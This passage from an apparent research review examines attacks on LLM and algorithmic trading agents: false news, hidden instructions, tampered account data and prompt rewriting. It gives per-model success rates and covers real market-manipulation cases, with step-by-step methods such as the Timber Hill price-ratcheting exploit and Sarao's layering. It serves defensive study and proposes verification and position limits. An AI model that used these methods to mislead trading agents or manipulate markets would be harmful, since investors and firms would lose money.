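| Model | False event | Market mood | Made-up indicators | Apparent agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
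| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, was much less likely than the other two to act on a false event, but made-up indicators misled it more often. Its average comes from only 25 combinations of attack and stock, and the standard error of about 10 points is too large to rank it against GPT-4o. The results do show that a more capable model can still be misled.

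GPT-5 ignored the false arrest report for the two stocks it did not own. For the three it held, the report changed between 33 and 100 per cent of decisions. Selling on such news could be reasonable for an agent that cannot check it. An agent that could search for confirmation before trading might do better, but the study did not test one.

### Moving the same reports to other companies' models

In the main experiment, a label marked each added item as adversarial. In a later test, the researchers removed the label and placed the false report at the top of the feed like an ordinary headline. They tried 12 reports that had worked well on the original agent on three stocks with four models.

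| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the reports when they carried the label, but the same reports changed almost half of its decisions without it. A safety test that labels its attacks could therefore mislead a firm into thinking its model is safe. The position of the report changed along with the label, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

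The attack transferred to models from three companies without access to them. Numerical attacks usually transfer best between models with the same features and training data, but any model that trades on the news can respond to a false story. These rates probably overstate how well an average false report would work, because the researchers picked the reports that worked best on the first model.

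### Why a changed decision may cost nothing

The researchers also ran the agent through two months of recorded prices for six stocks, starting with $10,000 and the ability to borrow another $10,000. The attacker could influence the agent's trades, but whether they made money depended on how prices moved. False good news every day left the agent $1,309 richer on average than it would have been without the attack, largely because of a $4,904 gain on the chipmaker Micron. False bad news left it $309 poorer.

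Each false report led the agent to trade about $16,000 of shares. *Fake News, Real Crashes* estimates that someone who traded just before the victims could gain roughly $10 per agent in a thinly traded stock, so making $10,000 would take about a thousand similar agents. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much orders move prices, and nobody knows how many agents read the same feed and would respond the same way. The attacker in this threat model also has no capital to trade with.

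*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* reports a similar gap between changed decisions and losses. The researchers attacked a team of agents in several ways and calculated how each successful change affected the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. Their most successful attack changed 97 per cent of the decisions it targeted, but the median effect on the portfolio was zero. For example, an order to sell does nothing if the portfolio holds no shares.

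### Attackers with feedback or inside access

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker more help. Its program rewrites genuine news by changing a number, a cause or the tone, and discards versions that differ too much from the original or that a detector flags. After each round, the program receives the victim's return and a record of which kinds of change altered the victim's decisions. It can also add instructions to the victim's prompt, for instance to make the victim overconfident. An attacker who can only post would have neither this feedback nor access to the prompt.

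The victim traded Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023 and retrieved its news from a collection that contained the altered stories. The attack changed 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67 per cent). Without feedback, the attack changed 13, and without access to the prompt, it changed 14. These differences are too small to show that feedback or prompt access helped the attack.

This success rate is less than half of the 62 per cent in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, although both studies count any changed decision as a success. Subtle edits to real stories may be weaker than invented arrests and resignations. Genuine stories may also have reduced the effect, since altered ones made up 69 per cent of what the agent retrieved. The studies also used different assets and agents, so the two rates do not show whether feedback helps an attacker.

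The victim's return fell only slightly, from 23.50 to 22.27 per cent. Three other methods, which Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison, altered fewer decisions but raised the return to between 39.86 and 52.73 per cent. Over a two-month period, a few lucky trades can outweigh the effect of an attack.

*TradeTrap* assumes an intruder who can interfere with the system itself. In one test, the intruder replaced the news about selected stocks with coordinated false stories and left the prices unchanged. An agent that chooses its own tools earned 11.59 per cent in a month with genuine news, 7.81 per cent with no added news and 5.26 per cent with false news.

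A second agent, which follows fixed steps, earned 5.83 per cent with false news. *TradeTrap* describes this as close to the agent's normal performance, but includes no matching run with genuine news. In the study's other tests, the same type of agent earned about 0.9 per cent when nobody interfered, so the claim that its fixed steps protected it is poorly supported.

Rewriting the first agent's own instructions cut its return from 7.81 to 0.89 per cent. This kind of prompt injection is much more powerful than posting instructions where an agent might read them.

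The largest loss came from false account data. The intruder made the second agent's records show that it always owned one stock, so it kept selling shares it didn't have. The price rose, and the agent lost 61 per cent of its money. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital, so a basic limit on position size would have prevented much of the damage. A similar attack hid the first agent's holdings from it, so it kept buying a rising stock and earned a higher return.

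### Whether a team of agents is harder to mislead

Some systems divide the work among several agents so that one can question another's conclusions. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* found that a well-designed team can reduce the damage from false posts. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* concluded that no team structure is robust in all conditions.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* used GPT-4o-mini to trade Apple stock in November 2021. In the teams of agents, separate analysts read social media, news and company financial accounts, and one or two coordinators combined their reports. The attacker posted only bad news about Apple, and the researchers assumed that a fixed fraction of the posts the agents read came from the attacker. The next table shows how much the attack changed the month's return, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

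| Attacker's share of posts | Single agent | Team, one coordinator | Team, two coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 45% | −5.7 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| 75% | −5.4 | −4.4 | −1.4 |

Both teams lost less than the single agent. But Apple's share price rose about 10% that month, so anything that discouraged buying was likely to reduce returns. In a month of falling prices, the same false posts might have saved the victim money. Posts that were randomly good or bad slightly increased the return of the team with one coordinator.

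*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* used five assets (Bitcoin, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple) over the first three months of 2026. The researchers chose a period later than the models' training data so that the models could not have learned those prices in training. They also used a stricter definition of success, counting an attack only if the trading team took the attacker's chosen action on a day when it would otherwise have done something else.

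Against a full team with analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, false news articles succeeded 19 to 22 per cent of the time, and instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded 24 to 30 per cent of the time. In each case, the attacker had altered a tenth of the items. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, but the results show no sign of the large advantage that false information had over instructions in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. That advantage may depend on the agent and on the text each attacker used.

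More false articles helped the attack only up to a point. Raising their share from 10 to 80 per cent increased the success rate for forced purchases from 19.1 to 30.6 per cent.

The researchers then compared simpler teams of three analysts, one each for prices, social media and news. In one design the majority decided, and in another a single agent decided from all three reports. The next table gives the success rates against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when the attacker could influence only one analyst.

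| Attack | Majority vote | Single decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| False news, to force a sale | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Injected instructions, to force a sale | 1.6% | 21.0% |
| False news, to force a purchase | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| Injected instructions, to force a purchase | 51.2% | 33.2% |

Voting almost completely prevented forced sales but often failed to prevent forced purchases. If one honest analyst votes to buy and the other votes to hold, the attacker gets a majority when the third reads a false story and votes to buy. At least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6 per cent of the days when a forced purchase was possible, close to the 44.2 per cent success rate for false news. When the attacker influenced two analysts through false news or injected instructions, the success rate rose to 68.7 per cent.

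The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that teams of agents generally did better than a single agent, and *Contagion on the Trading Floor* did not test a campaign of false good news, the attack against which voting failed in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*. Across three attacks meant to force purchases, including one on an analyst's own instructions, GPT-4.1 teams failed 29 to 48 per cent of the time and a single agent 70 per cent. With the Chinese model Qwen3, teams failed 60 to 82 per cent of the time and a single agent 88 per cent.

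*Fake News, Real Crashes* compares a single agent with three further designs, using eight stocks and one false item of each kind. The single agent changed 75 per cent of its decisions. A hierarchical team, in which three analysts reported to an agent that summarised their views for the trader, changed only 9 per cent. A chain consisting of a news analyst, a risk reviewer and a trader changed 28 per cent. When three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided, the rate was 74 per cent.

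The debate gave almost no protection because the analysts had all read the same false item. The researchers suggest that the analysts' discussion turned it into an apparent consensus. In the hierarchical team, the false story still reached the intermediate reports in every run, but the trader saw a more cautious summary and usually did not act on the story.

A similar arrangement did badly in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, where the GPT-4.1 team with a single decision-maker was the easiest of four designs to push into selling. Unlike the earlier team, it had no separate agent to combine the reports before the final decision, and its agents had different instructions. A team's reporting structure alone is not enough to predict how well it will resist false news.

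### Defences for text inputs

Cleaning the text can stop some hidden changes. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that converts look-alike letters back to ordinary ones. It defeated the letter-substitution attack in every test and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. It does not remove hidden words, and three of the four web-scraping libraries they examined also fail to remove them. A firm could pass its model only the text visible on the screen, but there are many ways to hide text, and no such filter catches lies in the visible text.

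Price data can help a model detect some false stories. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices and what had followed similar periods, and the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 out of 60. This check works best when a story conflicts with the market data. A false report of a sudden arrest doesn't, and GPT-4o still acted on false events 93 per cent of the time, even though it ignored made-up indicators.

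**Source verification** targets the false story itself. *Fake News, Real Crashes* proposes that agents act only on claims that a company has signed or officially filed, or wait until independent outlets confirm a story. The researchers tested neither idea. Their earlier review of 15 academic trading schemes found none that both verified a story's source and checked it against other outlets.

Confirmation has to come from sources that did their own reporting. Five accounts repeating one rumour add no evidence, yet false items that appeared to combine several sources changed 62 per cent of decisions. Waiting for confirmation also delays trades on true stories, which often start with one source. An agent that trades once a day could usually wait an hour, but one that tries to react within seconds would lose its advantage.

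Position limits reduce the damage when verification fails. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a false report led an agent with $20,000 to spend about $16,000. A rule limiting trades on an unconfirmed story to 10 per cent of the agent's funds would reduce that to $2,000. A 5 per cent fall in the price would then cost $100 instead of $800. The rule would reduce the agent's profits from true stories by just as much.

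A position limit should cover all positions together, or an attacker could post false stories about ten companies and use up the agent's funds through several small trades. It should also use the broker's records, because the agent that lost 61 per cent in *TradeTrap* was relying on its own records, which were false. None of these studies measured how well position limits work.

Telling an agent to be cautious is less reliable than a fixed limit. In one test in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the attack's average success rate was 70 per cent with aggressive instructions and 28 per cent with cautious ones. In the cautious case, the attack succeeded only on Amazon and Tesla, the two stocks the agent had already planned to buy, but it still worked 70 per cent of the time on each.

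Hierarchical review has the best measured result, with only 9 per cent of decisions changed. The researchers report almost no false alarms, but they did not test how the team responds to genuine dramatic news, and a team that ignores a false report of an arrest might also ignore a true one. The researchers recommend that future studies compare defences at settings where they block genuine news at the same rate, which would reveal this weakness.

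Review also depends on whoever makes the final decision. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, an insider who added text to the risk manager's input got the desired trade on more than 95 per cent of the days when the team would otherwise have done something else. The other agents' caution made little difference because the risk manager made the final decision. A position limit enforced by ordinary software rather than a language model would still have applied.

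## Real cases of misled trading algorithms

Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders repeatedly got a trading program to buy back shares for more than they had just paid for them. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a market maker owned by the US company Interactive Brokers. The traders worked from home through online brokers and had never seen the program's code. The case went through three Norwegian courts, so there is an unusually full public account of how the attack worked.

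### How the day traders moved Timber Hill's prices

The traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, did not know each other and found the weakness separately. Timber Hill's program usually kept a buy order and a sell order in each stock all day. It raised both prices when somebody bought from it and lowered them when somebody sold to it. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), it did this regardless of the number of shares traded.

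A market maker has good reason to raise its prices after a large purchase, because the buyer may know something or may want more. But Timber Hill's program also raised them after a tiny purchase, so anyone could move its prices cheaply. The traders used this in three stages:

1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's normal selling price.
2. They bought a few more shares at the new, higher price, and repeated this several times. Each purchase made the program raise both of its prices again.
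3. When the program's buying price was high enough, they sold everything back to it.

Here is an invented example in which the program moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

| Program's buying price | Program's selling price | What the trader does |
|---|---|---|
| 99.00 | 100.00 | Buys 1,000 shares at 100.00 |
| 99.50 | 100.50 | Buys 10 at 100.50 |
| 100.00 | 101.00 | Buys 10 at 101.00 |
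| 100.50 | 101.50 | Buys 10 at 101.50 |
| 101.00 | 102.00 | Buys 10 at 102.00 |
| 101.50 | 102.50 | Sells 1,000 at 101.50 |
| 101.00 | 102.00 | Sells 40 at 101.00 |

The trader pays 104,050 kroner, receives 105,540 and makes 1,490 before fees. The 40 extra shares lose 10 kroner, but buying them raises the value of the other 1,000 shares by 2,000 kroner. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the size of each trade, with 1,000 shares still moving them by half a krone, the trader would have lost about 540 kroner on the same trades.

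Larsen and Veiby also did the reverse. They sold a block of shares, pushed the price down with small sales and then bought the shares back. Other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the pattern, so the pair chose three thinly traded stocks, Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, and usually finished within a few minutes.

Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances and Larsen with 30. Veiby's gross profit was 243,000 kroner and Larsen's was 156,442 kroner. The total was worth roughly $75,000 at the time and averaged about 5,500 kroner per instance. Brokers' fees reduced these profits, and some attempts lost money.

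### An attack without a copy of the program

This was a black-box, targeted attack, and it was causal because the traders chose each trade after seeing the program's latest prices.

The traders did not need a surrogate model because a market maker publishes its output. Each small trade was a query, and the program responded with new prices. A query cost only the bid-ask spread on a few shares. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reported. The traders also received confirmation that they were dealing with Timber Hill, so they did not have to pick out one program in anonymous data.

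The traders wanted every order to fill, so the attack was not spoofing. Oslo's stock exchange still noticed it because the trades made prices swing sharply during the day. *Robotsaken* ("The robot case"; Kjøde, 2010), a talk on the exchange's investigation, describes well over 100 suspicious cases involving the same three member firms. In most of these cases, the three firms accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the trading. On 14 March 2008, Odfjell's share price moved so much that the exchange halted trading in the stock.

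But the exchange's automatic alarms had been going off since December. Larsen later blamed his getting caught on some larger trades he made while "bored in Florida", according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprint of a Financial Times report. An attacker who kept to small trades might have gone uncaught for longer.

Timber Hill's program followed a fixed rule, so the case is not direct evidence about neural networks. A network that sets prices would probably react less regularly, so an attacker would need more test trades to learn its average response. But if that response to small trades were too strong, the attacker could still profit from the same three stages.

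### Why the Supreme Court cleared them

Oslo District Court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to forfeit 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the prosecutors appealed. On 2 May 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of market manipulation. The small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand, because their purpose was to move the price. They also produced an artificial price, and its short duration did not matter. The judges followed a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a trader who held a share price down for one second, bought 4,350 shares and made almost 10 per cent within minutes.

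The majority acquitted under an unwritten principle that a criminal law does not cover conduct its makers did not mean to punish. They gave several reasons:

- Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded the trades as generally acceptable.
- The traders acted openly and gave no false information.
- They traded on a small scale and did little harm to the wider market.
- They helped to remove an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped repricing in this way.
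- A firm may sensibly choose a cheap program and accept that rational traders will sometimes exploit it.

The experts also pointed out that the traders usually bought only part of what Timber Hill was offering. Buying all of it would have been a stronger sign to others that the price was too low. Judge Webster, who wrote the main opinion, admitted to reaching this result with some doubt.

The two dissenting judges objected that the traders' only purpose was to profit from a price they had made artificial. They also rejected the comparison with outwitting a careless human, because a person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, whereas the program repeated its mistake for months until somebody noticed. They also mentioned a possible effect on a third party. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected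 the prices of the bank's derivatives.

The ruling did not make manipulating a program legal in general. In the talk *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), stresses the majority's doubts and the need to judge each case on its facts. A larger trader, or one who misled other investors, could well have lost.

### Decoy orders in US futures markets

US courts have dealt more harshly with fake orders. In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that placed small orders he wanted to fill and large orders he meant to cancel. The programs' designer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy", and took this to mean that they should draw a reaction from other algorithms. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), which describes one round of trading in copper futures.

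Coscia offered to sell a few contracts slightly above the market price, at $3.2755 a pound. His program then placed large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, which made demand appear to be rising. Once he had sold five contracts, the program did the reverse, placing a small buy order at $3.2750 and large sell orders for 184 contracts just above the market. He bought five contracts at the lower price, and the program cancelled the large orders. This took about two-thirds of a second.

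A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a gain of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts is only $62.50 before fees. But Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times in several markets over about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

Coscia had learned what to do by watching the screen, where he noticed that more trading took place when the orders on one side were larger than those on the other. Researchers use a similar imbalance to forecast prices, but Coscia found this relationship without training a model or knowing anything about the programs that reacted to it. His attack was black-box and targeted, and it used nearly the same pattern every time.

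The court record also identifies some of the firms that lost money. A witness from the trading firm Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from Teza Technologies described losing $10,000 in an hour. The founder of XTX Markets estimated its losses in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". All three firms rely heavily on algorithms. A legal publisher's summary of the Seventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Coscia* (2017) lists evidence that Coscia's large orders tricked algorithms and drove some traders out of the market. This evidence does not show whether any of the programs contained a neural network.

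The programs' design helped prosecutors prove Coscia's intent, because the programs cancelled large orders after a set time, when one began to fill, or once the small order had filled. On one exchange, 0.5 per cent of his large orders resulted in trades, compared with about 52 per cent of his small ones. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the figures were 0.08 and 35.61 per cent, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel. He received a three-year prison sentence.

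An attacker could avoid this evidence by using orders of similar sizes and letting more of them fill. That would make the attack riskier and probably less profitable. Prosecutors would also have to rely more on emails, computer code or a cooperative witness.

### Orders that stayed out of reach

Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, placed fake orders for E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted doing so between January 2009 and April 2014 and making at least $12.87 million. The next table lists the methods for which the agreement states a profit.

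| Method | How Sarao kept the fake orders from filling | Use | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of sell orders | A program moved them with the market, usually at least two price steps from the best price | 3,653 times | $9.67 million |
| Orders at the back of the queue | A program added one contract whenever another trader joined at the same price, which cost the order its place | 758 times | $1.32 million |
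| Orders for 2,000 contracts at the best price | He cancelled them by hand, mostly within two seconds | 802 orders | $1.88 million |

Sarao's layering program normally placed five sell orders at successive prices. When the best selling price changed, the program usually moved all five in less than half a second, so they stayed the same distance from it. Goldblum and colleagues' universal pattern also fixes its orders by their distance from the best price, but Sarao's pattern was far simpler, and he needed no gradients to design it.

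Sarao's layered orders were profitable for years in the E-mini, which was among the most heavily traded futures in the world, although Nehemya and colleagues argue that attacks through the order book work only on thinly traded stocks. A program that continually moves its orders with the market can partly keep up with a fast-changing order book, at least if its victims respond to something as simple as the total number of contracts on offer.

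Some of his fake orders stayed in the book for a long time. On 10 March 2014, he placed five sell orders for 300 contracts each, four to eight price steps from the best offer. They had a combined face value of about $140 million, and he left them in the book for almost an hour and a half. A detector that looked only for orders cancelled within seconds would have missed them. Futures traders deposit only a fraction of a contract's face value, so an attack of this size requires much less than $140 million in cash.

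The agreement states that Sarao induced "other market participants" to trade at prices they would not otherwise have accepted, but it does not identify them or distinguish programs from people. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes his program as tricking high-frequency firms' algorithms. That is likely, given how quickly the prices moved, but the facts he admitted do not establish it.

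Sarao is best known for his part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. He activated the layering program about 14 times that day, and his layered orders made up on average more than 20 per cent of the sell orders in the book while it was running. According to Fortune (2016), authorities argued that his orders added to the volatility and that other algorithms' rapid responses made it worse. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first blamed a mutual fund's large sale, an explanation that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange disputed. Sarao did not admit to causing the crash, and nobody has shown how much smaller it would have been without him.

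The trader blamed for the 2010 flash crash pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in a London jail, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). His case took much longer to surface than the Norwegian one, as prosecutors first charged him in 2015, six years after the scheme began.

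### Baiting cryptocurrency bots

On the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions, some bots look for other people's pending trades. If a user is about to buy a little-traded token, the bot buys some first, lets the user's purchase push up the price, and then sells. Traders call this a *sandwich attack*. The bots usually exploit other traders, but their predictable behaviour also makes them easy to lure into bad trades.

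In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from such bots in roughly 12 seconds. According to CoinDesk (2024), the indictment named three traders' bots as the targets. The brothers used bait transactions to find out how the bots traded, then placed eight more to lure the bots into buying. They also ran 16 *validators*, computers that add new blocks of transactions to the blockchain.

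A sandwich bot normally protects itself by bundling its purchase, the user's trade and its own sale, so that all three go through in order or none do. Bait alone could not break this bundle, so the brothers also needed to see a block's contents while they could still change them.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains how the brothers did this. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, in which an intermediary called a relay holds back a block's contents until the validator has signed a summary of it. The brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check them and released the contents anyway. The brothers could then replace the bait with transactions of their own and leave the bots holding tokens they could not resell. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

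The first half of this attack is a realistic gray-box attack on a trading program. The brothers knew the bots' past behaviour from a public ledger and needed only to place an attractive trade. The second half exploited a bug in the software connecting the bots to the market, which let the brothers see the bots' trades before choosing their own. A trader on a stock exchange would not normally have this advantage.

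The jury in their trial could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and the related charges, and there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the false fields had no effect on the relay because it never read them. She also noted that the trades did not take place "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reported.

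Her decision concerns only whether the evidence supported these charges, not whether the brothers behaved properly or broke other laws. Even so, an attacker's legal risk depends on where the victim trades. Coscia went to prison because he misled trading programs on a regulated futures exchange, whereas Clarke described Ethereum as having "no terms of use".

Similar traps have worked since. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) links to a report that JaredFromSubway, another well-known sandwich bot, lost $7.5 million to a "honeypot", a trap baited for it.

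### False news that moved prices

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent within minutes, erasing some $136 billion of market value. It recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the report. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and its apparent aim was publicity.

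The attack was black-box because the hackers needed no knowledge of anybody's trading model. They did need control of a trusted account, which made them stronger than the attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, who could only post from an ordinary account. The attack was also universal, since one message reached every person and program that followed the agency. It was loosely targeted, because the hackers could expect bad news to make people sell but could not choose a particular trade.

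On 7 April 2025, a false headline had an even larger effect in the other direction. Social media users spread the claim that President Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs for every country except China, and CNBC and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500 rose several per cent within minutes, then lost most of the gain after the White House called the report false. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5 per cent that day.

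No evidence has emerged that anybody planted the headline to make money, so it is better treated as an accident than an attack. It is still useful for testing defences, because a program that waited for a second source before buying would have found well-known news organisations carrying the story, even though none had confirmed it independently. An investor who bought at the top lost money that afternoon but might have made a profit by Wednesday, so a false report does not always cause a lasting loss.

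No reliable public figure exists for how much of the trading in either episode came from programs. The speed suggests that they played a large part, but even a complete list of automated orders would not show how many programs had read the false story. Some programs sell whenever the price falls past a set level. Market makers' programs may cancel their orders when trading becomes unusually fast, which makes prices fall further even if no program has read the news. In 2013, few programs could have interpreted a new sentence as well as a modern language model does, so the share that read the news may be quite different now.

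A slower kind of attack can make money for people with modest means. In 2018, an article falsely claimed that the property company Farmland Partners had fabricated 310 per cent of its previous year's earnings. The shares fell by more than 40 per cent in a day. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* reports that the people behind the article had shorted the shares beforehand. Shorting $10,000 of shares and closing the position after a 40 per cent fall would have made about $4,000 before costs.

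The same page describes a study by Austin Moss and Betty Liu of 125,475 articles from websites that accept contributions from the public, such as Seeking Alpha. False articles tended to appear shortly before companies announced their earnings, when many investors were paying attention and uncertainty was high. They also tended to be about companies whose accounts were hard to understand. The same timing and choice of company would suit an attack on an LLM trading agent, because the agent would have little clear information to check the story against. The study does not establish whether people or programs sold the Farmland Partners shares.

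### False prices from a genuine source

Price data can be badly wrong without any attacker. On the evening of 3 July 2017, after US markets had closed early for a holiday, several financial websites showed Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other companies all trading at $123.47. Amazon had closed at about $954, so its price appeared to have fallen by 87 per cent. The figures were test data from Nasdaq that third parties had passed on as real prices. Nasdaq said trading was not affected.

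A simple rule that rejects any price far from the last one could have caught this error. Nehemya and colleagues propose comparing two data suppliers, which might have failed here if both had passed on the same test data. That comparison could catch their own attack, which changed prices too little to trigger the simple rule.

An attacker can also trade to create a misleading price in a genuine feed. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg bought large amounts of a little-traded token called MNGO, which sharply raised its market price. The lending platform Mango Markets used that price to value his holdings, and its software let him withdraw about $110 million against them. Every price in the feed came from a real trade, so checking the data for tampering would not have helped. A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025. According to Toon, Clarke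 compared the Peraire-Bueno case to Eisenberg's.

### Attacks that nobody has documented

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of someone using gradients to attack a neural network in live trading. The programs in the Norwegian and Ethereum cases appear to have followed simple rules, and the court records on spoofing do not describe the victims' models. The attackers found what they needed by watching prices and making small trades. Because these methods worked, few attackers may have had reason to try anything more elaborate.

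However, a successful attack could easily stay hidden. A firm that discovered one would have little to gain by announcing it, because the details could reveal its strategy to competitors, worry its investors and invite others to try it. Many victims would never find out, because price predictors are wrong so often that a few extra bad forecasts look like bad luck.

For example, suppose an attacker costs a firm $500 a day on average, and the firm's daily profit normally varies with a standard deviation of $20,000. After $n$ days, the standard error of the firm's average daily profit is $20{,}000/\sqrt{n}$ dollars. The firm would need 6,400 trading days, or about 25 years, before the average daily loss was twice that standard error. If the attacker took $5,000 a day, 64 days would be enough. An attacker who takes little from each of many firms could therefore make a lot of money without any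 of them noticing.

Order data would not necessarily expose the attacker either, because an exchange can know who sent an order without knowing why. Goldblum and colleagues' white-box attacks on the Ford MLP added so few shares to the book that an honest trader gradually buying shares might place the same orders. To prove an attack, investigators would probably need the attacker's code or messages, as they had in Coscia's case.

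The known cases are therefore a biased sample. They mostly involve people who repeated an obvious pattern many times, took a very large sum at once or moved a whole market. The absence of other cases is still some evidence of how many attacks have happened. If each attack independently had a 1-in-20 chance of becoming public, there would be a 60 per cent chance that ten attacks had all stayed secret, but less than a 1 per cent chance that 100 had. The 1-in-20 figure is invented, and the true rate could be much lower.

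A firm could check for past attacks by storing every input its predictor received and every forecast it made. It could then remove small groups of other traders' orders from the recordings, rerun the predictor and look for orders that had an unusually large effect on the forecasts. If those orders often came just before trades that lost the firm money, it could ask the exchange whether the same account had placed the orders and taken the other side of the trades.

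## Surveys of deployed systems, practitioners and regulators

Court records rarely describe the model that an attacker fooled, so they can't show how closely real trading systems resemble the ones in the experiments. Most experiments on text assume that a language model reads outside news, that nobody cleans the text first, and that the model's answer leads to a trade without human review. Surveys, software tests and regulators' statements provide some evidence on each assumption, but much less on models that predict prices.

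### Twenty-seven practitioners

Rizvani and colleagues surveyed people who work in finance to find out whether their test system was realistic. They found candidates on LinkedIn and through other public sources, sent 83 invitations in September 2025 and received 27 anonymous replies. Twelve respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds, and about half were quantitative researchers. The next table shows how many respondents chose each answer; they could choose more than one for the second and third questions.

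| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How common is AI in your industry for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading? | Very common 7, common 6, somewhat common 6, rare 4, never used 2, not sure 2 |
| What do you use AI for? | Research summaries 13, internal tools or chat 12, scoring news sentiment 9, classifying headlines 9, generating trading signals 9 |
| Who prepares the news data? | Data providers 16, in-house team 10, shared responsibility 8, trading platform or broker 3, not sure 2 |
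| How realistic is it that manipulated news misleads an AI system into a wrong trade? | Very 9, somewhat 15, not realistic 2, not sure 1 |

Nineteen of the 27 said news-driven AI was at least somewhat common, but the question was about their industry, not their own firm. When asked about their own uses, including planned ones, only a third chose each news-related task. The two most popular uses were research summaries and internal chat, where a false story would usually have to mislead a person before it affected a trade.

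Depending on the views of the 56 people who did not reply, the share of all 83 who thought news-driven AI was common could be anywhere from 23 to 90 per cent. People who work with AI were probably more likely to answer. Rizvani and colleagues do not generalise from their sample, though it is larger than the sample of seven practitioners surveyed for *The Ephemeral Threat*.

None of the four questions the paper reports in detail covers whether firms filter incoming text or whether trades execute without human approval.

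### Software that passes on raw text

Rizvani and colleagues tested some of the software that such systems use. In mid-2025, none of the four web-scraping libraries they examined (Scrapy, BeautifulSoup, Cheerio and newspaper3k) converted look-alike letters to ordinary ones by default. They also found that Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, three platforms for building or testing trading systems, did not filter out look-alike letters or hidden text, and they warned the platforms' maintainers.

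Anyone can add a filter, so a default setting does not show what users do. The tests are also most relevant to people who collect their own news from websites. Most of the practitioners said data providers prepare their news, and the researchers do not know whether providers such as Refinitiv clean their headlines. The evidence that text goes unfiltered is therefore fairly good for home-made systems but weak for firms that buy their news.

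### Fifteen published designs

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews academic designs for LLM trading agents. The reviewers searched for papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and found 127 candidates. They read 40 in full and kept the 15 that described, in enough detail, an agent that makes at least some decisions itself. The other 25 were mostly surveys, benchmarks, simulations and studies of threats or defences. Two people then rated each design against nine criteria, four on coping with market crashes and five on security.

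To get full credit for handling news, a design had to record where each item came from and check it against other sources before acting. No design did both, and the detailed results indicate that none did either. Seven designs got no credit. Eight got partial credit, six for combining several opinions or signals, for example by voting or debate, and two for using curated or simulated data. *Fake News, Real Crashes* found that debate is a weak substitute for checking a source.

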